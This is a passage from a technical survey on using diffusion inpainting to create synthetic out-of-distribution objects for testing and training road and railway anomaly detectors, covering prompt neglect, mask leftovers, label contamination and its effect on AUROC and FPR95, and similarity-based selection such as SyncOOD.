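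A language model can write a longer list in seconds. Mütze and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in street scenes and received mostly animals and household items. Ilyas and colleagues, from the same research group, used a similar list of 90 names for their training data. Of these, 62 are animals, including the okapi, the manatee and the platypus. The list also contains cardboard, styrofoam and tyres, which are far more likely to lie on a real road. Asking for unusual objects seems to produce more exotic items than objects that might fall off a lorry. The 90 names also cover slightly fewer than 90 kinds of object, since "guinea pig" and "cavy" are separate entries and there are three entries for pylons.

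The exact object names may matter little for training. Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 names that also occur in their real test sets and retrained two detectors. The AP of a detector that uses no text fell by at most 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 points when they removed 20 unrelated names instead. The AP of a version of Grounding DINO on Lost and Found fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the matching names and to 25.1% without the unrelated ones. This second detector apparently lost more from the reduced variety than from the missing kinds of object.

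De Jorge and colleagues made a similar comparison, training with either their 25 street objects or 80 object names from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Neither list was consistently better, even on test sets that contained the same 25 street objects. But these experiments varied the training outliers, so they do not measure how much a detector's score would change if the test set were built from a different list of objects.

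Mütze and colleagues also tried choosing objects without judging what belongs on a street. They drew up to four random nouns from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, joined them and added the word "hybrid". This can produce objects that no list would contain and that have probably never appeared in a training photograph. But the results are hard to classify, because a random noun may name something abstract or a familiar vehicle, and nobody can say exactly what a correct mixture of four nouns looks like. A plain name such as "sheep" gives a person or an open-vocabulary detector a definite target. SyncOOD, a method for producing training data, instead uses the names of objects similar to the one it replaces.

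### How much of the photograph the model receives

The two sources of names belong to two complete procedures, which differ in their photographs and crops as well as their prompts.

| | Hybrid-concept inpainting | Single-concept inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Lost and Found test images with exactly one labelled object | NuImages, front camera |
| Object to replace | that object | a random object that overlaps the road |
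| Minimum object size | 3,000 pixels | 3,000 pixels |
| Prompt | up to four WordNet nouns and "hybrid" | a name from ChatGPT and "high resolution, standing on the road" |
| Crop | 512 × 512 pixels | 128, 256 or 512 pixels square |
| Result | 3,580 edits of 179 photographs | 4,102 images after manual removal of failures |

Mütze and colleagues set the 3,000-pixel minimum, about the area of a 55 × 55 square, so that a person could still judge the painted object. This minimum and the requirement of exactly one labelled object reduced the 1,203 Lost and Found test images to 179. The minimum also excludes the most distant obstacles, which are among the hardest to detect.

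In the hybrid procedure, the mask is an oval based on the old object's box. An oval leaves the corners of the box untouched, so the painted patch has no rectangular outline. An oval that just touches the sides of the box covers 79% of its area. A round object fits inside such an oval, but a car fills its box almost to the corners, so parts of its bumpers or wheels could remain in the photograph.

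Mütze and colleagues initially saw unnaturally sharp edges around the painted objects. They compared giving the model the whole photograph with giving it a 512 × 512 crop centred on the object. The crop produced smoother results and took much less computing time.

The single-concept procedure sets the crop size by the size of the object's box. A box of at least 256 × 256 pixels gets a 512-pixel crop, a smaller box above 128 × 128 gets a 256-pixel crop, and anything smaller gets a 128-pixel crop. The program enlarges the two smaller crops to 512 × 512 before inpainting, because Stable Diffusion works best at that resolution and has more latent cells to draw the object in.

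An object 60 pixels wide and 50 tall, which just meets the minimum, covers about 47 latent cells of 8 × 8 pixels at its original size. Enlarging a 128-pixel crop fourfold in each direction makes the object 240 × 200 pixels, so it covers 750 cells. If the program instead shrank an entire Lost and Found photograph from 2,048 pixels wide to 512, the same object would cover about three cells, too few for a recognisable animal.

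A small crop may show the model nothing but asphalt, with no horizon, vehicles or buildings from which to infer scale and light. Enlarging the crop adds pixels but no detail, and the program has to shrink the finished object before putting it back, which can make the object sharper or smoother than its surroundings. Ilyas and colleagues, who use the same three sizes, report that crop size greatly affects quality but give no measurements. When they paint several outliers into one photograph, they keep the centres at least 512 pixels apart so that the crops do not overlap.

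### Railways and bad weather

Railways have even fewer real test images than roads. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) introduced an early substitute, FishyRails. It contains 7,142 images made by pasting Pascal VOC objects into photographs from RailSem19, a collection of railway scenes, and adjusting brightness, blur and noise to make the objects fit.

In *Finding Dino*, Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024) made a rail test set with Inpaint Anything, a tool that takes the coordinates of a point in a photograph, finds the object there and uses a diffusion model to replace it with whatever a text prompt names. They then gave the same coordinates to SAM, which outlined the new object for the label. SAM outlines whatever lies at the point, whether or not it is the object in the prompt.

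Sinhamahapatra and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is limited where a photograph contains no suitable object to replace. This can easily happen on a clear stretch of track, which is also where an obstacle would matter most.

Scores on the rail set also depend heavily on which classes count as known. Only six do: train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. Trees and buildings are not on the list, but the labels mark only the inpainted objects as outliers, so a detector that correctly flags a tree as unknown gets a false positive. This lowered the score of the paper's pixel-by-pixel method, while a version that looked only at foreground objects avoided much of the problem.

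*SynRailObs* (2025) also combines SAM with diffusion models, putting obstacles into railway scenes to create training data. The paper acknowledges that its synthetic images differ visibly from real photographs in shadows, lighting and scale, and that it has too few backgrounds with darkness or heavy rain.

Since POC, work on road scenes has focused mainly on placement and weather. At about the same time as POC, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, painted unknown objects into Cityscapes scenes. In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize this work for using randomly sampled boxes, which can put objects in the wrong place or at the wrong size. Their own method controls placement and size, and it changes the weather by regenerating the whole scene.

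One pipeline starts from a semantic map, which labels every pixel with a class such as road or building. Stable Diffusion generates a new street scene from the map, and a text prompt sets the weather, the type of place and the time of day. ControlNet, an additional network, keeps the layout aligned with the map. A placement module then samples 64 boxes on the drivable area and scales them by perspective, and a detection network learns to predict similar boxes from the scene. Finally, an inpainting model fills a box with an object such as a horse or a sofa, and Grounded SAM supplies the mask.

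Liu and colleagues set the height of box $i$ to $h_i = H/y_i$, where $H$ is the image height and $y_i$ is the box's vertical position, and make the width proportional to the height. They intend boxes near the vehicle to be larger, but the formula does this only if $y_i$ is measured upwards from the bottom of the image. It also differs from the perspective rule for a flat road, under which height grows in proportion to the distance below the horizon. The formula gives a rough size and does not account for how large a horse or a shoe really is.

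To test the module, they compared their images with RoadAnomaly21, the 100 web images of SegmentMeIfYouCan. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a neural network extracts. The distance was 175.2 with the perspective rule and 190.2 without it, so the rule brought their images closer to RoadAnomaly21. However, 100 images are very few for this measure, and it reflects differences in scenery as well as in placement.

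The ClimaOoD collection contains 10,230 training pairs, each an image with its outlier mask, and 1,200 test pairs chosen by hand. It covers 93 kinds of object in six types of place, including tunnels and petrol stations, and six conditions (clear, cloudy, rain, fog, snow and night), a far wider range than any real test set covers.

ClimaOoD achieves this range by giving up the main advantage of inpainting, a real background. For bad weather, POC relies on photographs taken in bad weather. ClimaOoD can put fog in a tunnel, but a generative model produces every pixel of the scene. If a detector gives ordinary road a higher anomaly score in such an image, the cause could be the fog or the way the model painted the road.

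Liu and colleagues also describe the 1,200 test pairs as selected from the training set, but do not say that they removed those pairs from it. Anyone who trains a detector on that set should check for overlap before testing on the pairs.

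## When the new object keeps too much of the old one

When Ilyas and colleagues made training data for their detector, they tried to replace 9,952 cars with outliers such as penguins and sofas. In 1,307 cases, or 13.1%, an automatic check found another car where the outlier should have been. A simpler check could easily miss these cars, because the region does contain an object and that object fills the old bounding box about as well as the original car did.

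### Counting the cars that came back

The check relies on Grounding DINO and works as follows.

1. The program cuts out the part of the edited photograph around the old car's box. On whole photographs, Grounding DINO often missed the painted object.
2. It gives Grounding DINO the requested name and the original class together, for example "penguin . car".
3. If Grounding DINO finds a penguin, the program labels it OOD and fits a new box to it.
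4. If Grounding DINO finds a car, the program puts the original pixels back and keeps the label "car".
5. If Grounding DINO finds neither, the program drops the label, so the region counts as neither a car nor an outlier.

Ilyas and colleagues call the fourth step label reassignment. They do not retry after a failure, so their data contain 11% fewer outliers than they attempted to paint.

Label reassignment raised the trained detector's AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Without it, the 1,307 regenerated cars would carry the OOD label while tens of thousands of similar cars carry the label "car", which gives the detector contradictory examples. This result applies only to training and to the detection of ordinary cars.

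The 13.1% rate comes from Grounding DINO. Ilyas and colleagues reviewed part of the data by hand but give no error rate for Grounding DINO's check, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The prompt contains only two names. If the model paints a lorry where a car stood, neither "penguin" nor "car" fits, although a lorry is ID too. Listing every training class in the prompt would cover this case, but each extra name would give Grounding DINO another chance to mislabel a real outlier.

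The other 8,645 replacements did not all succeed either, because they include the regions where Grounding DINO found nothing. The rate also comes from one generator and one set of photographs, and Ilyas and colleagues do not sort the failures by cause. Evidence on the causes comes from other work, most of it on everyday photographs.

### When the surroundings outweigh the prompt

*HD-Painter* (Manukyan, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) describes two common forms of prompt neglect, in which the model either fills the hole with more background or completes a nearby object that the mask partly covers. Its examples include a car continued where the prompt asked for flames, and an animal continued where it asked for a boat. In a street scene, filling with background leaves a patch of asphalt labelled OOD, and completing a nearby object can turn a parked car's visible bonnet into a whole car.

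They suspect the denoising network's self-attention. It works like cross-attention, except that each position in the latent grid scores the other positions instead of the prompt's words, and mixes in their content. A position inside the hole can therefore draw most of its content from the car next to it. They found that filled positions were often very similar to surrounding positions that matched the prompt poorly, which supports this explanation.

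Their remedy needs no retraining. Let $A_{ij}$ be the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$. If $i$ lies inside the hole and $j$ outside it, the program replaces the score with

$$\tilde A_{ij} = c_j\,A_{ij}$$

where $c_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well position $j$ matches the prompt. To compute it, the program adds up the cross-attention between that position and the words of the prompt, subtracts the median over all positions, divides by the maximum and cuts off anything below 0. At least half of all positions therefore get a $c_j$ of 0. The program makes this change only during the first half of the denoising steps.

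A second measure adjusts the latents at each step to strengthen the cross-attention between the prompt and the hole. Adding this adjustment directly can move the latents away from those the network was trained on, which lowers image quality. Manukyan and colleagues instead use it to replace the random noise that some samplers add at each step, and scale it to the same spread as that noise.

The test used 10,000 combinations of photograph, mask and prompt from COCO. A separate object detector checked whether the requested object appeared in the masked region.

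| Method | Requested object found |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 inpainting | 51.4% |
| Variant of Stable Diffusion inpainting used as the base | 59.0% |
| Base with the cross-attention push only | 62.7% |
| Base with the self-attention change only | 64.2% |
| Base with both | 67.6% |

These prompts named the class of the object under the mask, so the model only had to paint a car where a car had stood. Although the requested object suited its surroundings, the base model still failed in 41% of cases by this measure. Some of these may be failures of the checking detector, which can miss an object that is there. Painting an object that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as a penguin among parked cars, is probably harder, but the test contains no such replacements.

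Even with both changes, about a third of the attempts failed. The cross-attention push also adds computing time, because the program must calculate a gradient through the network at every step. Retraining is an alternative. When Manukyan and colleagues rebuilt SmartBrush, the model trained on object-shaped masks, it reached 66.4%, but its automatic score for visual appeal fell from 4.96 to 4.85.

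Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, trace part of the problem to training with random masks. Sometimes the mask covers an entire object that the caption does not mention, and training still rewards the network for painting that object. They argue that the network can then learn to treat some random noise patterns as signs of an object. Changing the random seed can avoid such a failure but cannot remove a cue that remains in the photograph.

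### Similar objects nearby

Street photographs often contain a row of parked cars. If the mask covers one of them, self-attention can carry features from the others into the hole.

Jiang, Hassanpour and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *PixelMan* when they moved objects within a photograph. The program has to fill the place the object left, and other editing methods sometimes painted the object there again, in one example leaving three oranges where there should have been two. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to information that leaks through self-attention from the object itself, its moved copy and similar objects. Their program finds those regions and sets their attention scores to minus infinity, so their weights are zero in every self-attention layer at every step.

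An invented example shows how this differs from the change Manukyan and colleagues make. Suppose a position inside the hole has scores of 2 for a parked car, 1 for the road and 1 for the rest of the hole. The network raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

| Method | Weight on the parked car | Weight on the road | Weight on the rest of the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
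| Ordinary self-attention | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Manukyan and colleagues, with $c_j = 0$ for car and road | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Jiang and colleagues, with the car blocked | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying a score by zero still leaves a positive weight, since $e^0$ is 1, so the parked car still supplies about a fifth of the content. Blocking removes the car's contribution completely, but the program must first find every similar object, and the tester needs access to the model's internals. Blocking also discards anything the other cars could have contributed to the new object's scale and lighting. In heavy traffic, this could leave little of the street to draw on. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on moved objects, where the hole should contain background, so its effect on a request for a penguin is unknown.

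### What a mask leaves behind

If a mask misses even a thin strip of the old object, the model can draw the object again. Pobitzer, Janicki and colleagues (2024) found this in *Outline-Guided Object Inpainting with Diffusion Models* when they tried to remove cars from a COCO photograph. The dataset's masks did not quite cover a car beside a horse. The prompt described a beautiful empty scene and the negative prompt contained the word "car", yet all three results they show have a car there. In another photograph, a bus came back both with the empty-scene prompt and with no prompt.

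They then used the effect deliberately. To create new versions of an object for training data, they shrank its mask with a kernel 12 pixels wide, which leaves a rim about 6 pixels wide around the hole, narrower than one 8-pixel latent cell. In one test they replaced everything outside the object with noise, and the model still painted a bicycle from its outline without a text prompt. Other outlines were too generic. The outline of a bus, for instance, was not enough without the street around it.

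The rim affected colour as well as class. New versions of a yellow bus had yellow parts, because the model continued the paint it could see at the edge. The rim also controlled size. With the full mask and a text prompt, the new object often filled only part of the hole, so the old label no longer fitted it. When Pobitzer and colleagues added 100 generated images to the 100 real ones used to train a segmentation model, its average AP fell from 9.21 to 9.00 with full masks but rose to 9.48 with a rim. If the goal is a different kind of object, such as a penguin, the same rim pulls the result towards the old object's class, colour and size.

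A mask that closely follows the car preserves its silhouette even when every pixel of the car is removed, because the inpainting network receives the mask as an input. Manukyan and colleagues noticed that when a precise mask had a recognisable shape, Stable Diffusion's inpainting model tended to follow that shape instead of the prompt. In their tests they therefore masked the object's convex hull, the smallest outline without dents that encloses it. The hull changes a giraffe's silhouette a great deal but a car's only a little, so a plain rectangle hides a car better.

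In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) slightly enlarge the object's mask and then inpaint the whole box around it, so that neither the old object's rim nor its silhouette carries over to the new one. The box also covers the corners, which an oval mask would miss.

RONIN, the method in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting*, provides a measurement for masks that cover only part of an object. It uses inpainting to detect OOD objects, not to build a test set. An ordinary detector first labels the object, perhaps wrongly, and RONIN then repaints it as a member of that class. If the new version differs strongly from the original, the object counts as OOD. When the detector has labeled an OOD object a cow, RONIN is in effect replacing the object with the prompt "cow".

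The test varied how much of the object's box the mask covered, from 25% to 100%. Small masks preserved so much of the original object that even objects given the wrong name still looked similar to the originals. On outliers from COCO, AUROC was 88.5% with a quarter of the box masked and 91.6% with the whole box masked. On outliers from OpenImages, another image collection, it rose from 90.4% to a peak of 93.8% at 80% coverage, then fell to 92.6% at full coverage.

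RONIN works best when the mask leaves a little of the original object visible, because an in-distribution object should still look like itself after inpainting. A tester who wants to replace the object should instead mask all of it.

### Shadows and larger masks

A mask that covers a whole car may still leave the car's shadow on the road. Wang and colleagues argue that a model may paint a new car because a shadow without an object would look unrealistic. They also list the mask's shape, similar objects nearby and fine texture around the masked area as possible causes, but do not measure how much each contributes. They suggest extending the mask by 5 to 20 pixels to remove leftover detail.

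Enlarging the mask by 20 pixels will cover a rim and a soft edge, but rarely a long shadow. Suppose a car 1.5 metres tall appears 75 pixels tall, so one metre at its distance is 50 pixels. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, its shadow is 2.6 metres long. If the shadow falls sideways, it extends 130 pixels, and the extra 20 pixels cover less than a sixth of it. The tester has to mask the shadow separately or use a program that removes objects along with their shadows.

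Larger masks also cause problems. Extending a 100 × 60 pixel box by 20 pixels on each side makes it 140 × 100, which more than doubles its area. The model then repaints more of the road and perhaps part of a neighbouring car, and it has more room to paint background instead of the requested object.

A tester can't undo this damage by pasting only the new object back into the original photograph. The POC pipeline pastes its objects this way, but it paints them onto free road, so the original pixels around them show road. If a sheep replaces a car, pasting brings back any part of the car that the sheep doesn't cover.

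The old object can also remain inside the masked area if the denoising strength is below 1. A strength of 1 prevents this but also removes any guidance from the old object's size and colours.

Another option is to remove the car and its shadow with one program, then use an inpainting model to paint the sheep onto the empty road. If the inpainting fails, it will probably leave an empty patch, which is easier to spot than another car. But either step can fail, and the generated area includes everything the car and its shadow covered.

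### Whether newer models fail less

Newer models seem less likely to invent objects when no one has asked for any. Wang and colleagues had people check a set of inpainted test photographs for unwanted objects. They counted 274 cases for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "background" and 27 for FLUX.1 Fill, a larger model released in 2024. An automatic judge flagged more cases, 675 and 72, but ranked the two models in the same order.

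Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy lowered the human count for FLUX.1 Fill to 5. It replaces the text prompt with a blurry estimate of the hidden region, calculated from the visible surroundings. The estimate is close to an average of everything that could plausibly be there, so it steers the model away from objects that don't fit the scene. This helps to clear a road, but it also hinders adding an out-of-place object such as a penguin. The method therefore suits the first stage of a two-stage replacement but not the second.

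Unusual objects may even have become harder to generate. Yang and colleagues, who used Stable Diffusion to replace objects in COCO photographs, observed that stronger models such as Flux and Qwen Image mainly produce realistic objects that suit the scene. They say these models tend to be worse at painting objects that do not belong there and give less precise control over the region to be changed, but they report no failure rate.

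Training data may explain this. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) built object-replacement examples for *VibeEdit*, an image editor controlled by marks drawn on the photograph. A language model had to choose a replacement from a different category that was plausible in context and of a suitable size, and FLUX.1 Fill then painted it. An editor trained on such pairs gets many examples of plausible substitutions and few of implausible ones, such as a penguin in a traffic lane.

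The headline scores of recent editors do not measure how often a replacement fails. On 419 test cases, an automatic judge gave VibeEdit an overall score of 79.9 and gave FireRed, the best of the editors that worked from written instructions, 67.4. The score combines success, local image quality and preservation of the rest of the picture across five types of edit (addition, removal, replacement, movement and changes of attribute), so 79.9 does not mean that 20% of replacements fail. Zhao and colleagues chose the cases mainly to test whether an editor changes the right one of several similar objects, so the cases do not focus on absurd requests.

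### What regenerated objects do to a test score

Suppose a tester builds a test set with the failure rate that Ilyas and colleagues found and removes none of the regenerated cars. The label contamination $c$ is then 0.131. Suppose also, as in the earlier example with 10% contamination, that the detector is perfect and the regenerated cars score like ordinary ID objects.

In the comparisons behind AUROC, the object labelled OOD is a true outlier with probability $1-c$ and then always scores higher. With probability $c$ it is a car and scores higher half the time. The result is

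$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c) + \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2} = 0.934$$

Under convention (a), 95% of the regenerated cars pass as normal and no true outlier does, so

$$\text{FPR95}_{(a)} = 0.95\,c = 12.5\%$$

Under convention (b), the detector has to flag 950 of every 1,000 objects labelled OOD. Only 869 of them are true outliers, so it also has to flag 81 of the 131 cars, or 62%, and with them 62% of the ordinary ID objects. In general,

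$$\text{FPR95}_{(b)} = \frac{c-0.05}{c} \quad \text{if } c > 0.05, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The same perfect detector gets these results at other levels of contamination:

| Contamination | AUROC | FPR95, convention (a) | FPR95, convention (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.990 | 1.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.975 | 4.8% | 0% |
| 6% | 0.970 | 5.7% | 16.7% |
| 8% | 0.960 | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| 13.1% | 0.934 | 12.5% | 62% |
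| 20% | 0.900 | 19.0% | 75% |

Convention (b) lets a detector miss 5% of the objects labelled OOD, so regenerated cars do no harm until they exceed that share. Then the detector can flag the required 95% only by flagging some of the cars. In a test set with 100 objects labelled OOD, going from five regenerated cars to six raises the perfect detector's FPR95 from 0% to 17%.

The measure also no longer separates good detectors from mediocre ones. At 13.1% contamination, and under the same assumption about regenerated cars, even a perfect detector can't score below 62%. A much worse detector, which has to flag 60% of all ID objects to catch every true outlier, also scores 62%.

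AP is less affected. The perfect detector ranks the true outliers first, so precision is 100% until recall reaches 87%, and false alarms come in only after that. AP is about 0.96 when there are as many ID objects as objects labelled OOD, and about 0.87 when there are 100 times as many. It can't fall below $1-c$.

For anomaly segmentation, $c$ is the share of pixels labelled OOD that actually show ID objects. One regenerated car of 40,000 pixels counts about as much as 13 outliers of 3,000 pixels each, so the share of failed edits can be a poor estimate of the share of mislabelled pixels.

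Regenerated cars may also look odd enough to score somewhat higher than real ones, in which case the damage is smaller than in the table. But this can favour the wrong detector. A detector that reacts to traces of the generator would flag every painted patch, whatever it shows. It would rank the regenerated cars above all the real ones and get an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0% under both conventions, beating the perfect detector on this test set. Including correctly labelled painted cars, as the test sets of de Jorge and colleagues do, would expose this flaw.

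A tester who plans to use convention (b) therefore needs evidence that contamination is below 5%, which can come from inspecting a random sample of edits by hand. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no regenerated object among 59 edits would be $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. A sample of about 59 edits with no regenerated objects is therefore the smallest that supports the claim with 95% confidence.

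### Objects that are part old and part new

Some failed edits mix the car with the new object. A partial mask can produce a sheep with a wheel at one end, and a strip of yellow paint at the edge can produce a yellow sheep. Mütze and colleagues requested mixtures with the word "hybrid", but these appear by accident, and it isn't always clear what to call them.

A change of colour alone is easy to classify, because under the SegmentMeIfYouCan rule on novel colours a yellow sheep is still a sheep. A woolly body with a windscreen and four wheels is harder to classify. One viewer may call it a strange vehicle and another a strange animal, and we can't tell which is right from the list of training classes.

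Label reassignment does not resolve such cases because it has no category for a mixture. With the prompt "penguin . car", the program treats the result as either an outlier or a regenerated car, so some of the 1,307 cars may have been partly penguins, and some of the accepted outliers may have kept parts of a car.

Leftover parts of the old object also complicate pixel labels. If part of a car's bumper survives next to a complete sheep, the outline used as the label may or may not include the bumper. If it is included, a detector that correctly treats it as part of a car is penalized. If it is left out, flagging it counts as a false alarm, even though a bumper without a car is a strange thing to find on a road.

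How the tester labels mixtures can change which detector has the higher AUROC. For example, a set of 100 edits might contain 80 clear outliers, 10 clear cars that the tester removes, and 10 mixtures. Detector A scores the mixtures like ordinary cars, and detector B scores them like outliers. Both otherwise separate outliers from ordinary cars perfectly. If the mixtures count as OOD, A has an AUROC of 0.944 and B has 1. If they count as ID, A has 1 and B falls below 1. If the tester marks them "void" and leaves them out, both detectors have an AUROC of 1.

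Leaving out mixtures of the old and new objects avoids an arbitrary decision, but it also makes the test easier by removing some of the most difficult objects. A tester can report the number of mixtures and the scores under each choice, so that readers can see whether the ranking of detectors depends on that choice.

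## How different the new object should be, and when it is too different

A shop mannequin has the height, outline and clothes of a person, so telling the two apart is a hard and useful test for a detector that has learned the class "person" but has no class for mannequins. A penguin is a much easier test. Testers therefore have good reason to request outliers that resemble the training classes. But the more the requested object resembles a person, the more likely the finished edit is to show a person instead. Requesting something stranger reduces that risk but produces more edits with no recognisable object.

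### Kind and appearance

The label decides whether an object is OOD, while its appearance affects how hard it is to detect. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives an extreme example. If a model classifies facial expressions, an OOD image can show a face from the training data with an expression the model never learned, and almost everything else in the image stays the same. A car in a new colour is not OOD if the model was trained on cars.

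Labels are only a rough guide to whether two objects are of different kinds. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) points out that images with different labels can have similar content, which led researchers to filter borderline cases out of their OOD sets.

Researchers also sort outliers into "near" and "far", but in two senses. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark mainly for image classifiers, near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they show, while far-OOD images also come from an obviously different domain, such as handwritten digits instead of photographs. By that definition, every sheep painted into a Cityscapes street is near, because the street stays the same. Montoya and colleagues instead compare the outlier's class with the training classes. Pascal VOC includes dogs, horses and sofas, so foxes, zebras and beds are near outliers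 for a detector trained on it. This sense is more useful for inpainting, because the tester can control how near an outlier is by choosing the object.

### Near outliers get the wrong name, far ones get overlooked

For models that classify whole images, outliers are harder to detect when they resemble ID images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 detectors on a new set of 655 OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set and on older sets. The best FPR95 depended heavily on the choice of outliers. It was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 16.9% on a set built to contain no ID objects, and 65.0% on the new images.

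A high error rate does not prove that the outliers are hard, because some of them may be ID objects, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found in older test sets. Under convention (a), a perfect detector would also have an FPR95 of 65% if 68% of the supposed outliers were ordinary ID objects. A tester who paints near outliers has to rule out this contamination before calling the test difficult.

Object detectors behave differently. Those that Montoya and colleagues tested found more of the near unknown objects, but also more often gave them the name of a known class, for instance by boxing a zebra and calling it a horse. The team suggests that detectors differ because they first have to find the object, and one that has learned to find horses will probably draw a box around a zebra too.

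AUROC and FPR95 barely reflected any of this. A set of inpainted near outliers therefore mostly tests whether a detector confuses classes, while a set of far outliers mostly tests whether it detects the object at all. Averaging the scores from the two sets can hide that a detector does well on one and badly on the other.

### A band of similarity

*Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents SyncOOD, a method designed to produce outliers that are near the in-distribution data, but not too near. These outliers are used for training detectors, not testing them.

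1. The program gives GPT-4, a language model, the list of training classes and the name of one of them. It asks for objects of similar use and size that are not on the list. The prompt includes an example: for "person", suitable answers are a mannequin, a sculpture, a scarecrow, a doll and a puppet.
2. Stable Diffusion's inpainting model repaints the whole box of the original object, with one of the suggested names as the prompt.
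3. SAM outlines the new object, and the program replaces the old box with one that fits. It discards the edit if the two boxes overlap too little.
4. An object detector trained on the ID classes describes the old object and the new one as two lists of numbers, called features. The program keeps the edit only if the similarity of the two lists lies between a lower and an upper limit.

If $z_{\text{id}}$ holds the features of the original object and $z_{\text{edit}}$ those of its replacement, the condition in the last step is

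$$\epsilon_{\text{low}} < \frac{z_{\text{edit}} \cdot z_{\text{id}}}{\lVert z_{\text{edit}} \rVert\,\lVert z_{\text{id}} \rVert} < \epsilon_{\text{up}}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity. It is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. It is 1 when the features are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

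A small network then learns from the accepted outliers and the original objects to classify an object as ID or OOD from its features. The rest of the detector does not change.

Liu and colleagues show edits from six intervals of similarity. Above 0.9, they always found some failed edits and blur. In one example, the prompt asked for a raft in place of a ship, and the result is hard to identify. The edits became more realistic as the upper limit was lowered. In the lowest interval, below 0.5, the model sometimes wrote the requested word in the picture instead of painting the object, or produced something unnatural that distorted the picture.

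So a similarity of 0.95 usually means that the edit barely worked, not that the program has found an excellent near outlier. Similarity also compares only appearance, as represented by one detector, so it can't determine whether the new object belongs to a class the model already knows. Even a flawless raft would be a doubtful outlier for a model trained on Pascal VOC, because it could count as a "boat", which is one of the dataset's classes. Ilyas and colleagues point out that neither the overlap test nor the similarity filter catches a car that the model has replaced with another car.

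The limits also depend on the detector that computed the features. A different network may score the same pair of objects at 0.7 instead of 0.9, so a tester can't reuse limits that were set for another detector.

### Why better training does not validate the band for testing

To measure what the band contributes, Liu and colleagues trained once with edits inside it and once with the same number of edits chosen at random. They tested both versions on real photographs and reported FPR95 under convention (a).

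| Training classes | Real outliers from | Random edits | Edits within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | COCO | 39.29% | 36.44% |
| Pascal VOC | OpenImages | 13.68% | 13.34% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 25.45% | 22.67% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 15.32% | 12.96% |

Three of the four improvements are between 2 and 3 percentage points. The fourth, 0.34 points, is probably noise. Varying the number of training images between 2,000 and 14,000 moved FPR95 on the same OpenImages photographs between 12.96% and 13.87%, without any clear trend.

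The photographs used for this comparison have their own weaknesses. They follow the field's usual benchmark, and Montoya and colleagues found that its supposed outliers include people and dining tables, which are both Pascal VOC classes. A standard detector trained on Pascal VOC also drew no box in 36% of the COCO images, so those images did not affect the scores.

Even without these problems, the result would support the band only as a way to choose training data. A detector can still learn a useful boundary from a training set with some blurred rafts, because thousands of other examples outweigh them, but every blurred raft in a test set is a test case with a wrong or missing answer. The comparison also changes both limits at once, so the gain may come from removing failed edits, which would help a test set too, or from concentrating on objects that confuse the detector, which might not.

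Choosing objects by how much they confuse one detector also makes the test unfair to that detector. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 200 of 1,000 painted outliers, and their misses are unrelated. If a tester keeps the 200 objects that A misses and adds 200 of the others at random, A misses 50% of the new set and B about 20%. SyncOOD's band selects less crudely but creates a bias in the same direction, since it looks for objects that its own detector represents much like the originals. A tester who wants to select hard outliers should measure similarity with a network that is not being tested.

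The lower limit removes lettering and distorted shapes, but it can also remove a well-painted sofa only because it looks nothing like the car it replaced. Object detectors miss far outliers like this most often.

### The background counts too

The similarity of two objects also depends on what surrounds them. Liu and colleagues replaced a bird in a photograph with two different objects, then repainted parts of the background without changing the new objects.

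| | Similarity to the bird, original background | Similarity to the bird, edited background |
|---|---|---|
| First new object | 0.617 | 0.361 |
| Second new object | 0.727 | 0.475 |

Both similarities fell by about a quarter of a point, although nothing inside either object's box had changed. This is probably because each feature in such a detector combines information from a wide area, part of which lies outside the box. Two objects made from one photograph can't show how large the effect usually is, but they do show that a low similarity doesn't prove an object is malformed. At 0.361, the first object would fall in the same interval as the painted lettering.

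In a test set, a detector could flag an inpainted sheep because the model also altered the kerb beside it. Mask-based inpainting is meant to rule this out by keeping the original surroundings, but the generator may still leave finer marks in the pixels.

Training results also suggest that the setting matters. When Liu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate the same kinds of objects as separate pictures instead of painting them into scenes from the dataset, FPR95 on COCO rose from 36.44% to 51.99%. They argue that a detector can recognise such an object as OOD from its unfamiliar context and therefore learns little about the object itself.

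### Pushing a picture towards the boundary

SyncOOD selects images after inpainting them, while SynOOD, a method for training image classifiers, adjusts each image as it is generated. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the SynOOD process, which starts from an ID photograph, such as one of a panda. An image-captioning model lists everything in the photograph except the main subject, for example bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing. Stable Diffusion's inpainting model then uses this list as its prompt.

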